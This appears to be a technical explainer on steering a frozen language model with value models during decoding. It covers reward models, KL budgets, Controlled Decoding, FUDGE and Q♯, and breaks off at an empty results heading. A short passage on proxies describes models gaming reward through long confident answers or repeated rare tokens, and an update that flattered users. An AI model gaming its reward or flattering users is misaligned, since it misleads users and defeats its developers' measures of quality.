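# Value Models as Guides for Token-by-Token Decoding of a Frozen Language Model

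## What a guidance model is and where it acts

A guidance model is a second model that steers a language model as it generates text. The steered model is called the base model, and its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay frozen. At each step, the guidance model, or guide, changes the probabilities used to choose the base model's next piece of text. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, use the term more broadly for any already aligned model that provides a signal during generation, even one that only supplies shifts to the base model's internal activations. Many guides are value models, which estimate how good a partial response will be once complete.

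### How a language model picks a token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A neural network takes a prefix, which is the prompt plus any response generated so far, and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. One word gets nearly all of the probability after "the United States of", an example from Calvin University course notes, while hundreds of tokens are plausible after "My favourite film is".

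Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text and can miss a good sentence that opens with a less likely word. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after excluding the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the process repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

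The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a modest change at each step can add up to a large change in what the model writes. The standard decoding settings only reshape the base model's own probabilities, without using any information about how good the text is.

### Preference data and reward models

Information about quality usually comes from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one; some datasets use another language model as the judge. Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, this is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a finished response. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns comparisons into scores:

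P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of one point means that the annotator should pick A about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices annotators made. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 3 has meaning only in comparison with other rewards.

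A single number represents people's preferences only crudely. Annotators' preferences change while they work and depend on how the question is framed, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that ordering.

A more immediate difficulty for steering is that the score arrives only at the end of the response. A 200-token response involves 200 choices but receives a single score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as zero at every token except the one that ends the response. A low final score therefore doesn't show at which token the response went wrong.

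The reward model can be run on unfinished text as a shortcut, but it was trained on complete responses, and a fragment such as "No, because" could begin an excellent answer or a terrible one. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises an earlier method, ARGS, because whole-response rewards applied to partial text give noisy signals for single tokens.

### The value model

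Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the average reward of the finished response if the base model writes the rest. One could estimate this value by sampling, say, a hundred complete continuations (rollouts), scoring each with the reward model and taking the mean, but doing so for every candidate token at every step would be far too slow. A value model is a network trained to predict that mean from the prefix alone.

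Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, the response so far reads "Your opening is", and the base model gives "slow" and "dull" a probability of 0.5 each. Responses that continue from "slow" mostly go on to suggest a cut, and they receive an average reward of 3. Those that continue from "dull" mostly stop at the complaint and receive an average of 1. The prefix then has a value of 2, and adding "slow" raises the value to 3. The two words differ in value because of what the base model tends to write after each, and a reward model applied to the four-word fragment would have little basis for a score.

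Guided decoding multiplies each token's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the value the guide assigns it. The guidance strength, λ, sets how strongly the values affect token choice, and at λ = 0 the base model writes as it would alone. FUDGE, a method from 2021, had already paired a frozen generator with a separate scorer of prefixes.

### Why steering stays near the base model

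If "slow" is worth more, it may seem odd to leave "dull" any probability at all. The usual answer involves KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the next token it is the sum, over all tokens, of

p(steered) × ln( p(steered) / p(base) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the story example, raising the probability of "slow" from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the expected reward from 2 to 2.6 and produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. Raising it to 1 lifts the reward to 3 but increases the divergence to 0.69 nats, so the last 0.4 points of reward add 0.50 nats, much more than the first 0.6 points did. The divergence rises most sharply when probability moves to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. If "slow" had started at 0.01, raising it to 0.8 would have produced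 a divergence of more than 3 nats.

The divergences at each token add up over a whole response. Mudgal and colleagues limit their comparisons to totals below 10 nats because steered models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. For a 100-token response, this limit allows an average of only 0.1 nats per token, which is one reason it matters which tokens a guide influences most.

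A budget is meant to protect the grammar, knowledge and coherence carried by the base model's probabilities, which a reward model trained on preference pairs checks only indirectly. Lambert reports that over-optimised models repeat themselves, switch languages, fill the text with special characters or give readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers. Drift also brings forgetting when a model's weights change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose 2026 results Lambert summarises, found that the KL divergence between a model before and after tuning very closely predicted how much it forgot of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). A frozen model forgets nothing, and switching off the guide restores its original behaviour, but its text can drift just as far while the guide is on.

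### Changing the weights or changing the sampling

The established way to make a model follow preferences is fine-tuning, which changes its weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model on good example responses, fit a reward model, and then train the language model to increase its reward, with a penalty for KL divergence from its starting point. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the classic algorithm for the last stage. It samples responses from the model in training, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) does not need a separate reward model. For each response in a preference pair, it takes the log-probability under the model in training minus the log-probability under a fixed reference copy. It then adjusts the weights to make this difference larger for the chosen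 response than for the rejected one.

A fine-tuned model runs at the same speed as before, but its preferences are fixed in its weights, so changing them or moving to a new base model means training again. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that tuning can overwrite what a model knew, and that outsiders cannot tune a proprietary model without access to its weights. Guidance leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can raise or lower λ between responses. It helps less with proprietary models, because a guide needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every step and many closed systems do not provide them. The term "training-free" also fits value models poorly, because someone has to train the guide.

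Prompting and activation editing also steer a language model without changing its weights. Prompting adds instructions or worked examples to the input, and the base model then decodes as usual. It needs few resources, though Wang and colleagues note that small differences in wording can change the results considerably. Activation editing changes the network's internal computation during generation, for instance by adding a "steering vector" to its hidden states. A guidance model changes only the base model's output probabilities.

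Filtering acts on complete responses. Its best-known form, best-of-N, samples N responses from the base model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This shifts the output distribution surprisingly little. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 3.9 for 128, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. But best-of-N can only choose among responses that the base model already writes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this as the basic limit of all methods that sample and select. Block-wise guidance sits between filtering and token-level steering. It samples several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there.

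Pan and colleagues ran one method from each group on the same small chat model, Llama 2 7B. Unaided, the model withstood 37.6% of a set of adversarial attacks. A prompting method raised that to 66.6%, an activation-editing method to 97.8% and a filtering method to 98.0%. The filtering method also refused 36% of harmless questions, compared with 5% for the unaided model and under 1% with activation editing. Because each group was represented by a single method, and none used a value model, these results are better evidence about the particular methods than about the groups. Papers also classify methods differently. Pan and colleagues count SafeDecoding, which steers generation with a specially trained expert model, as fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues count it as guided decoding.

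### The guide as a stand-in

A guide is a proxy in two senses, and each can go wrong without the other.

A guidance model is used in place of fine-tuning the language model. The best solution to the RLHF objective is known. It is the base model's distribution over complete responses, with probability shifted toward those with high reward. A guide is meant to produce text from roughly that distribution without changing the base model's weights. Some guides imitate a fine-tuned model directly. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes one such method, emulated fine-tuning, which steers an untuned model using the difference between another model's tuned and untuned versions.

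Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that finding the ideal model's next-token probabilities would require summing over every possible continuation of the response. That sum is infeasible to compute, so token-level methods approximate it. The approximation can also fail for reasons particular to the two models involved. Gan and colleagues used nine models and six benchmarks to test guides that propose tokens whenever the base model is unsure. Some pairs beat the unguided base model and others fell well below it, and the same base model could gain or lose depending on its guide. When one Qwen model guided another, results got worse on all six benchmarks. These guides were not value models, but the experiment shows that a good model is not necessarily a helpful guide.

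The guide is also an indirect stand-in for human judgement. A value model predicts the score of a reward model, which is trained to imitate annotators' choices. Those choices, made in a controlled setting, are supposed to reflect what users want. Lambert, in a lecture, calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy". These approximations fail when a model is optimised hard against the score. The model can earn reward with long, confident answers that help no one, or by repeating rare tokens that raise the score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, that flattered users to an extreme degree. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version; only some expert testers said that it felt off. That failure came from training the weights, but a guide fitted to the same signals would also favour flattery.

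These two failures look different in an experiment. A guide that imitates fine-tuning badly earns less reward than the fine-tuned model would have, so measuring reward reveals the problem. A guide that follows a flawed reward model can earn high reward while the text gets worse. This can happen even with a perfect value model, because it predicts the reward model's mistakes too. Detecting it requires a judge that wasn't used to train the guide.

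### What researchers disagree about

The definition of value given above assumes that the base model finishes the response alone, but in practice the guide also steers the later tokens. After some tokens, the base model usually writes something poor but could write something excellent with a little help. The guide could score such a token by the average result or by the best result within reach, and each option leads to a different training target. Other methods don't predict the final reward at all. *LLMdoctor* (2026), for example, extracts a separate reward for each token from how the base model's behaviour varies on preference data.

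Methods also differ in how often they intervene. Many adjust every token. Gan and colleagues found that runs tended to do worse when the guide supplied more than about a fifth of the tokens. They read the high rate as a symptom of bad guidance, and a simple cap on interventions did not help. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) also treats when to apply an outside signal as a separate problem.

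The biggest claim for guidance is that it can replace fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues argue, based on the small comparison above, that methods without weight updates can match or beat fine-tuned models on safety and helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues tested both best-of-N and token-level guidance, and their results were less favorable to token-level guidance. Best-of-N did best among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, and it approached the fine-tuned models but did not beat them.

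## Scoring a token by what the base model would go on to write

A guide can score a token by the average reward of the responses that the base model would write after it without guidance. Mudgal and colleagues built their method, Controlled Decoding, on this value. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at a very similar method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*.

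### The value of a candidate token

If s is the current prefix, z is a candidate token, and V(s) is the value of s, then the score of z is V(s + z), the value of the prefix with z appended. Reinforcement learning normally distinguishes the value of a situation from the value of an action in it (the Q-value), because one action can lead to several situations. But appending a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the Q-value of z equals V(s + z), as Han and colleagues point out. A network that scores prefixes is therefore enough to guide decoding.

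The definition also implies that V(s) is the average of V(s + z) over all next tokens z, weighted by the base model's probabilities, because a rollout from s begins with a token drawn from those probabilities. Drawing one more token from the base model therefore doesn't change the value on average, so a guide can raise the expected reward only by changing the probabilities.

A prefix's value depends on which model continues it and with what decoding settings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a guide in *Length Value Model* to predict how much longer a response will run, and define its value for a fixed model with fixed decoding settings. The same model produces different rollouts at a higher temperature, so the same prefix can have a different value.

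### From values to probabilities

Mudgal and colleagues treat the choice of the next token as a trade-off. Let p(z) be the base model's probability for z and q(z) the steered probability. They look for the q that maximises

λ × [ Σ q(z) V(s + z) − V(s) ] − Σ q(z) ln( q(z) / p(z) )

The bracketed term is the expected gain in value from drawing the next token from q instead of p. The last sum is the KL divergence from the base model. With guidance strength λ, a gain of one unit of value justifies up to λ nats of divergence.

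To solve this, first rewrite λV(s + z) as the logarithm of e^(λV(s + z)). The two sums then merge:

Σ q(z) ln( p(z) e^(λV(s + z)) / q(z) ) − λV(s)

The products p(z) e^(λV(s + z)) are positive, but they don't generally add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

q*(z) = p(z) e^(λV(s + z)) / Z

Replacing the product by Z × q*(z) turns the whole objective into

ln Z − λV(s) − KL(q ‖ q*)

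Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique best choice is q = q*. To get q*, the guide multiplies each base probability by e^(λ × value) and then renormalises, which is called exponential reweighting. This is equivalent to adding λ × value to each token's logit before the softmax.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) derives the same formula by setting a minimum for the expected value of the next token and finding the distribution that meets it with the least divergence from the base model. In this derivation, λ is a Lagrange multiplier that can differ at every step. It measures how fast the divergence, in nats, grows as the required value rises. Controlled Decoding keeps λ constant, so it shifts the probabilities a lot where the candidates lead to very different rewards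 and hardly at all where they lead to similar ones.

Take three candidate tokens, A, B and C, where the base model prefers A but tends to write much better responses after C.

| | Base model (λ = 0) | Value | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Probability of C | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Expected value | 0.36 | | 0.49 | 0.72 |
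| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | | 0.14 | 0.93 |

At λ = 2, the weights are 0.6 × e^0.4 ≈ 0.90 for A, 0.3 × e^1.0 ≈ 0.82 for B, and 0.1 × e^1.8 ≈ 0.60 for C. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.32, gives the probabilities in the table. Always choosing C would raise the expected value to 0.9, but the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The objective for that policy is 2 × 0.54 − 2.30 = −1.22, compared with 0.12 for the reweighted distribution and 0 for the unchanged base model.

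As with reward-model scores, only differences between values matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels when the weights are renormalised. C overtakes A once e^(0.7λ) exceeds 6, at a λ of about 2.6. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling λ, so guidance strengths from papers that scale their values differently are hard to compare. Han and colleagues use a strength of 5 in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues, whose values all lie between −1 and 0, use one of magnitude 100 and count a token as notable if it shifts the prediction by more than 0.01.

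### Learning from finished rollouts

The most direct way to train the guide is to use each rollout's final reward as the target for every prefix of that rollout.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) had already labelled every prefix with the outcome of the finished text, but the outcome was an attribute, such as a formal style, rather than a reward. Its classifier estimates the probability that the completed text will have the attribute, whether or not the prefix has it yet. In one test, FUDGE had to end a line of verse with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it could have generated "clear" next, but it generated "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth.

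For this task, Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings on 10 million samples from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The samples contained essentially no correct couplets. When FUDGE completed 154 Shakespeare couplets, 44% passed a rule-based checker, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for GPT-2 alone. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, mostly because the checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. The test is narrow, but it shows that a guide can learn to plan for an outcome that almost never occurs in its training texts, if those texts contain the parts that make up the outcome.

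FUDGE follows Bayes' rule and multiplies each base probability by the classifier's probability, with no exponential. If the values in the table were probabilities of having the attribute, FUDGE would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. With a perfect classifier, this rule samples exactly from the base-model texts that have the attribute. FUDGE has no setting for steering strength. Yang and Klein note that scaling the classifier's logits would steer harder, but they don't do it because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. The objective in exponential reweighting already includes an adjustable λ.

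Mudgal and colleagues adapt the recipe to rewards under the name CD-FUDGE. For each rollout with final reward r, they minimise

½ Σ ( V(prefix) − r )²

over all prefixes of the response. Squared error leads to the average because the mean of a set of numbers is the single prediction with the smallest total squared error. Suppose half the rollouts from a prefix earn 1 and the other half earn 0. No training example has the target 0.5, yet 0.5 is the best prediction. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the training gradient is, on average, the same as if the true values had been available as targets, provided that the base model wrote the responses. Any single target can still be far from the mean, and most long prefixes occur only once in the data, so the network has to average over prefixes that resemble one another.

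Small changes to this loss can alter what the network learns. Zhang and colleagues warn against weighting errors by anything that depends on how a rollout turns out, which includes the common practice of averaging the error within each response before averaging across responses. Suppose a prefix leads equally often to a 20-token response with reward 1 and an 80-token response with reward 0. The prefix's value is 0.5. If each response's error is divided by its length, the short response counts four times as much, and the best prediction becomes 0.8. The guide would then favour prefixes whose good responses are shorter than their bad ones.

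*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* objects more broadly that giving every prefix of a response the same target ignores how much each token contributed, and that the trained values tend to become nearly uniform after the first few positions. A guide with uniform values cannot distinguish better tokens from worse ones. The paper instead proposes a loss that requires only the average predicted value across a response to match its reward, so individual values can vary. With guidance at every token, this loss beat ordinary regression on both base models and both benchmarks in the paper. On general instructions, for example, a separate reward model scored Qwen3-1.7B's responses at 1.81 without guidance, 3.13 with regression, and 5.53 with the new loss.

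The experiment shows that noisy targets can leave a guide too flat to be useful, even where regression is correct in theory. The improvement does not make the new loss a better estimate of the base model's average, because many sets of token values have the same mean and the loss does not force each value to equal the expected reward from its prefix. The experiment also used existing datasets of responses instead of rollouts from the base model, so the guarantee for CD-FUDGE did not apply to the regression used for comparison.

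Other models can begin the rollouts as long as the base model finishes them. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had four DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, start solutions to mathematics problems. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model complete it from each point. After filtering, this produced 2.5 million labelled examples. The value model therefore trains on beginnings that the smallest model might rarely write, which is useful because guidance also leads the base model to partial solutions it would seldom reach alone.

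### Learning from the next prefix

CD-Q, the other training method of Mudgal and colleagues, uses the Bellman identity that V(s) is the probability-weighted average of V(s + z) over the possible next tokens z. The network's current predictions for the extended prefixes can therefore be averaged to give its target for s. In the three-token example, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would give a target of 0.36. The actual reward is the target only for the token that ends a response. Over many updates, information about the reward spreads backwards from the ends of responses to their beginnings. Each update treats the target as a constant, so training adjusts the network's prediction for s and not the predictions used to compute the target.

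This target averages over every possible next token, whereas CD-FUDGE uses only the path that a rollout happened to take. The average is weighted by the base model's probabilities, so the target also works with text that the base model did not write. However, training then needs those probabilities at every position. Another drawback is that the network learns partly from its own predictions, including their errors. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of learning, known as bootstrapping, as "notoriously unstable with deep networks".

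Mudgal and colleagues compared CD-Q and CD-FUDGE on two tasks. In predicting the length of complete responses, CD-FUDGE was much noisier. In picking the better response from human preference pairs, CD-Q was right 63.1% of the time and CD-FUDGE 62.9%, compared with 70.9% for the reward model behind both. On the preference task, the choice between the two targets therefore affected accuracy much less than replacing the reward model with either guide.

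Han and colleagues use TD(λ), a standard temporal-difference method that mixes the two kinds of target. Its λ is not the guidance strength, so it is written λ_TD here. The target is a weighted average of the predicted values one token later, two tokens later and so on, together with the final reward. Each predicted value gets λ_TD times the weight of the one before, and the final reward gets the remaining weight. At λ_TD = 1, the target is the final reward alone, as in CD-FUDGE. At λ_TD = 0, it is the predicted value after the next token alone, which is close to CD-Q, except that CD-Q averages over all possible next tokens instead of using the one that actually came next.

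Han and colleagues set λ_TD to 0.95 in most experiments and 0.98 in one. At 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.38 for a prefix 20 tokens from the end, but under 0.01 for a prefix 100 tokens from the end. So for early prefixes in a long response, the guide learns almost entirely from its predictions for later prefixes. Setting λ_TD to 0 made the results slightly worse on a summarisation task. On chat, GPT-4 preferred responses produced with their guide to those produced with an otherwise similar guide with λ_TD = 1 in about 65% of comparisons.

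Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result for response length, with λ_TD = 1 performing best. They gave each generated token a small fixed penalty and discounted penalties further in the future. If n tokens remain, the target is −(1 − γ^n), where γ is slightly below 1. The exact target at every position can therefore be computed without a reward model, and replacing it with a prediction would help little. Preference rewards are noisier and arrive only once per response, which probably explains why some bootstrapping helped Han and colleagues.

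### Scoring only the likely tokens

A network that reads the prefix plus one candidate token and outputs a single value must run once for each candidate. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so scoring all of them this way at every step is impractical. A network can instead read the current prefix and output a score for every token at once. Controlled Decoding needs only one call to its guide per generated token.

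Han and colleagues found the one-pass design harder to train. Rare tokens hardly ever appear in the rollouts, so their scores get almost no correction and can take arbitrary values. Ignoring the scores of unlikely tokens helped a lot, and so did a design that gives rare tokens the prefix's general value by default, but neither performed as well as the network that outputs a single value. Zhou and colleagues saw a smaller difference in the same direction. On their validation set of competition mathematics problems, guided accuracy was 67.4% with the single-value design and 66.4% with the one-pass design.

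Han and colleagues therefore score only the k tokens to which the base model gives the highest probability, and give all other tokens the average value of those k. Without the average, the unscored tokens would in effect have a value of zero. If the scored tokens all had values near −0.5 and λ were 5, the probability of every unscored token would rise by a factor of about 12 relative to the scored ones, for no good reason. Results were considerably worse when they left the average out. Yang and Klein avoid the problem by excluding all tokens outside the top 200.

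The approximation can miss good tokens to which the base model gives low probability. With k = 2 in the three-token example, the guide scores only A and B, and C gets their average of 0.35 instead of its true value of 0.9. At λ = 2, C's probability is then 0.11 instead of 0.26, which is close to its probability under the base model alone.

A small k is often enough. At a fixed strength of 5, Han and colleagues got better results with 10 or 20 candidates than with 100 or 200. They suspect that a small k keeps the text closer to the base model. A longer list may also make it more likely that a badly overestimated token wins. Zhang and colleagues found that the right number depends on the aim. When they steered mathematics answers towards brevity, going beyond two candidates made little difference. When they wanted responses of an exact length, their score rose from 29.3 with one candidate to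 72.1 with 128, since a longer list is more likely to contain a token that leads to the right length. A short list also makes it possible to guide some closed models. Han and colleagues guided GPT-3.5 using only the five most likely tokens at each step, which OpenAI's interface provided.

### Choosing among blocks

The same value model can select whole stretches of text. Mudgal and colleagues call this variant blockwise best-of-K:

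1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, all starting from the current prefix.
2. Append each continuation to the prefix and score the result with the value model.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest value and discard the others.
4. Repeat from the new prefix until the chosen continuation ends the response.

K and M determine how strongly the method steers, so it has no λ. If M is long enough for a whole response, the method is ordinary best-of-K with the value model in place of the reward model. Smaller blocks allow more corrections, but each correction can add divergence from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues apply the best-of-N bound to each block, which is 0.64 nats at K = 4. A 128-token response can therefore diverge by up to 2.5 nats in blocks of 32 tokens and up to 10.2 nats in blocks of 8. In their tests on helpful and harmless dialogue, shorter blocks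 generally gave a worse balance between quality and divergence.

The base model writes every candidate block, so the guide can't assemble an odd phrase token by token. But choosing the block with the highest value also favours whichever block the guide overestimates most. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did poorly when the reward was response length, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect its noisy predictions were the cause.

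Wang and colleagues, who built the mathematics dataset, apply the method to long chains of reasoning. Their value model predicts whether a partial solution will end up correct, incorrect or unfinished, and the probability of "correct" serves as the value. If the search kept only one candidate at each step, all later candidates would share its beginning, including any mistakes, so it keeps several partial solutions and samples two new blocks from each. When the solutions are complete, a vote weighted by their values picks the final answer. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best, whereas Mudgal and colleagues stopped at 32. With blocks that long, the search uses the value model only a few times per solution, and each judgement is based on a lot of text.

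Wang and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each completion, which Zhang and colleagues advise against. Unfinished completions are the longest and count as failures, so the predicted chances of success are probably somewhat too high. This could affect which block is chosen if some blocks led to long failures more often than others, but a uniform overestimate would not.

### The case for a fixed target

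Han and colleagues' main argument for scoring tokens by the base model's unaided continuations is that it makes training more stable. In PPO, a value network is trained alongside the language model. Each update changes how the language model writes, which changes the values the network should predict. Errors in those predictions then distort the next update. With a frozen base model, the correct values never change, so a developer can collect rollouts once, fit the value model by ordinary regression, and check it directly. To check theirs, Han and colleagues sample ten completions of each half-finished response and compare the mean reward with the value model's prediction.

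Their experience with PPO fits this account. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, they tried three implementations and more than 20 combinations of settings, and training remained unstable. When they trained for three qualities of a summary at once, the model alternated between them and eventually collapsed on one. This is fair evidence that PPO is hard to tune, but weaker evidence that the moving target is the cause, because PPO differs from their method in several other ways. They present the explanation as a hypothesis.

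The other premise is that a good base model needs only small changes. If the guide shifts each choice slightly, the steered model continues much as the base model would, so the base model's average reward is close to what the steered model will earn. Stronger guidance can widen the gap between the two rewards, because the base model's average doesn't account for the guidance applied to later tokens.

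Zhou and colleagues accept the argument from stability but reject the value as the target. They also learn from the base model's rollouts, so their target is just as fixed, but they summarise the rewards differently and prove that a guide using the plain average can choose the wrong branch. Stability is thus a reason to keep the base model frozen and learn from its rollouts, but it doesn't settle whether the guide should learn the average reward.

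Mudgal and colleagues claim optimality only for the one-token objective, which they describe as "more restrictive" than the whole-response objective used in RLHF. Han and colleagues present the same formula as the solution to the whole-response problem. Their derivation adjusts the probabilities at one step without accounting for later steps, but making a token more likely changes which prefixes follow, and the guide will steer at those prefixes too. The formula is exact for a guide that intervenes once and then leaves the rest of the response to the base model.

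## Scoring a token by the best result still reachable

The plain value of a prefix is its average reward over unguided rollouts, which is too low a score for a risky opening that later guidance could turn into a good response. Zhou and colleagues built Q♯ (pronounced "Q sharp") around the soft value, which is the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for diverging from the base model, that a steered model could achieve from the prefix.

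### The soft value

Let η = 1/λ be the weight on divergence, so that at η = 0.1 each nat subtracts a tenth of a point of reward. The soft value V\*(s) of a prefix s is the highest achievable expected reward minus η times the KL divergence, both taken over the rest of the response. A finished response has no tokens left to choose, so its soft value is its reward.

At an unfinished prefix, the guide must find the next-token probabilities q that maximise

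Σ q(z) V\*(s + z) − η KL(q ‖ p)

This is the one-token problem again with V\* in place of the plain value, so exponential reweighting solves it. The maximum is η ln Z, where Z is the total of the reweighted probabilities before renormalisation. That maximum is the soft value of s, which gives

e^(V\*(s)/η) = Σ p(z) e^(V\*(s + z)/η)

Soft values therefore follow the same averaging rule as plain values once they are exponentiated. Applying the rule to longer and longer prefixes until every response has ended gives

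V\*(s) = η ln( average of e^(r/η) over base-model rollouts from s )

The soft value describes an optimally steered model, but rollouts from the unguided base model are enough to compute it. Zhou and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work and contribute a method for learning it, with a proof of convergence.

The formula requires that appending a token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix. If a token instead triggered a web search with an unpredictable result, the guide could make the search more likely but not change what it returned. The guide should therefore value the search at the plain average of the soft values that follow each result. Averaging the exponentials would overstate the value by treating the result as something the guide controls. When a model only writes text, the only randomness is in the choice of tokens, which the guide can shift.

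A guide with exact soft values also solves the whole-response problem. It gives each token the probability p(z) e^(V\*(s + z)/η) / e^(V\*(s)/η). When these probabilities are multiplied over a response, every intermediate soft value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The product is the base model's probability for the response times e^(r/η), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. This is the ideal distribution of the RLHF objective.

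Unlike the plain value, the soft value changes with guidance strength. When η is large, it is close to the average reward plus the reward variance divided by 2η, so a prefix with uncertain results gets a small bonus. As η approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest reward that the base model has any chance of earning.

### A tree with two branches

Zhou and colleagues show the difference with a two-branch tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. In the right branch, the base model makes one more choice, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise.

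| | Plain value | Soft value at η = 1 | Soft value at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right branch | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

The plain values favour the left branch. At η = 0.1, the soft values favour the right branch, whose soft value is 0.1 × ln(0.05 × e^10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.70. Making the good ending nearly certain requires a shift of about ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which carries a penalty of 0.30 against a reward of 1. At η = 1, the penalty for the same shift would be 3, so a guide can change the second choice only slightly, and the left branch is again preferred. The preference switches at an η of about 0.73.

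Suppose that the base model picks each branch half the time and that η is 0.1. A guide with plain values goes left with probability 0.62. When it goes right, the values at the next choice are 1 and 0, so it almost always picks the branch worth 1. Its expected reward is 0.44, or 0.32 after subtracting the divergence penalty. A guide with soft values goes right over 99% of the time, and its expected reward is nearly 1, or 0.63 after the penalty.

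Stronger guidance makes the plain guide worse. When λ rises from 10 to 50, the plain guide goes left 92% of the time and its expected reward falls to 0.17. Zhou and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the plain guide's expected reward tends to 0.1, while the soft guide's tends to 1.

They also argue that the plain guide can diverge further from the base model, because a guide's divergence approaches ln(1/p), where p is the base model's probability for the branch the guide settles on. Their calculation leaves out the second choice on the right branch, which adds another 3.0 nats. With that included, the left branch requires more divergence only if the base model is more than 20 times as likely to go right as left.

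The example refutes the claim by Han and colleagues that reweighting by plain values solves the whole-response problem. The one-token result of Mudgal and colleagues still holds. If a guide steers only the first choice and the base model then continues alone, the left branch does yield twice as much reward on average.

### Learning from the prefixes that guidance produces

Rare high rewards make soft values hard to estimate. At η = 0.1, a rollout with reward 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the average as one with reward 0. But ten rollouts from the right branch would all have reward 0 about 60% of the time, making the estimated soft value 0 instead of 0.70.

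Q♯ trains its network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, for example as a probability for each of several reward ranges. The decoder then computes the soft value from this distribution. The distribution does not depend on η, so the same network works for every guidance strength. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, a single probability describes the whole distribution.

The training data come from repeated rounds:

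1. The base model writes part of a response under the current guide, up to a randomly chosen point. In the first round it writes this part alone.
2. The base model finishes the response without guidance.
3. The final reward becomes the label for every prefix after the switch.
4. The new examples join the old ones, and a fresh guide trains on all of them.

These rounds address the risk that a guide trained only on the base model's own text will be accurate on that text but wrong on the prefixes that guided decoding produces. The base model still writes every ending, so only the mix of prefixes changes from round to round.

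Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics question and dropped questions whose solutions were all right or all wrong. A second round of data raised accuracy on their validation sets from 82.3% to 83.5% for grade-school problems and from 67.4% to 68.5% for competition problems, but further rounds did not improve it much. Within a single round, labelling every prefix after the switch, rather than only the prefix at the switch, raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.9 points. Fitting the distribution, rather than using squared error, raised it by 0.9 and 2.0 points.

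The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward distributions. The error bound grows with the number of possible tokens and is loose when the base model rarely succeeds. The proof covers a variant that picks a random token at each switch, which the practical version doesn't do. It supports the choice of target but gives little indication of how many rollouts a real language model needs.

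### Mathematics results

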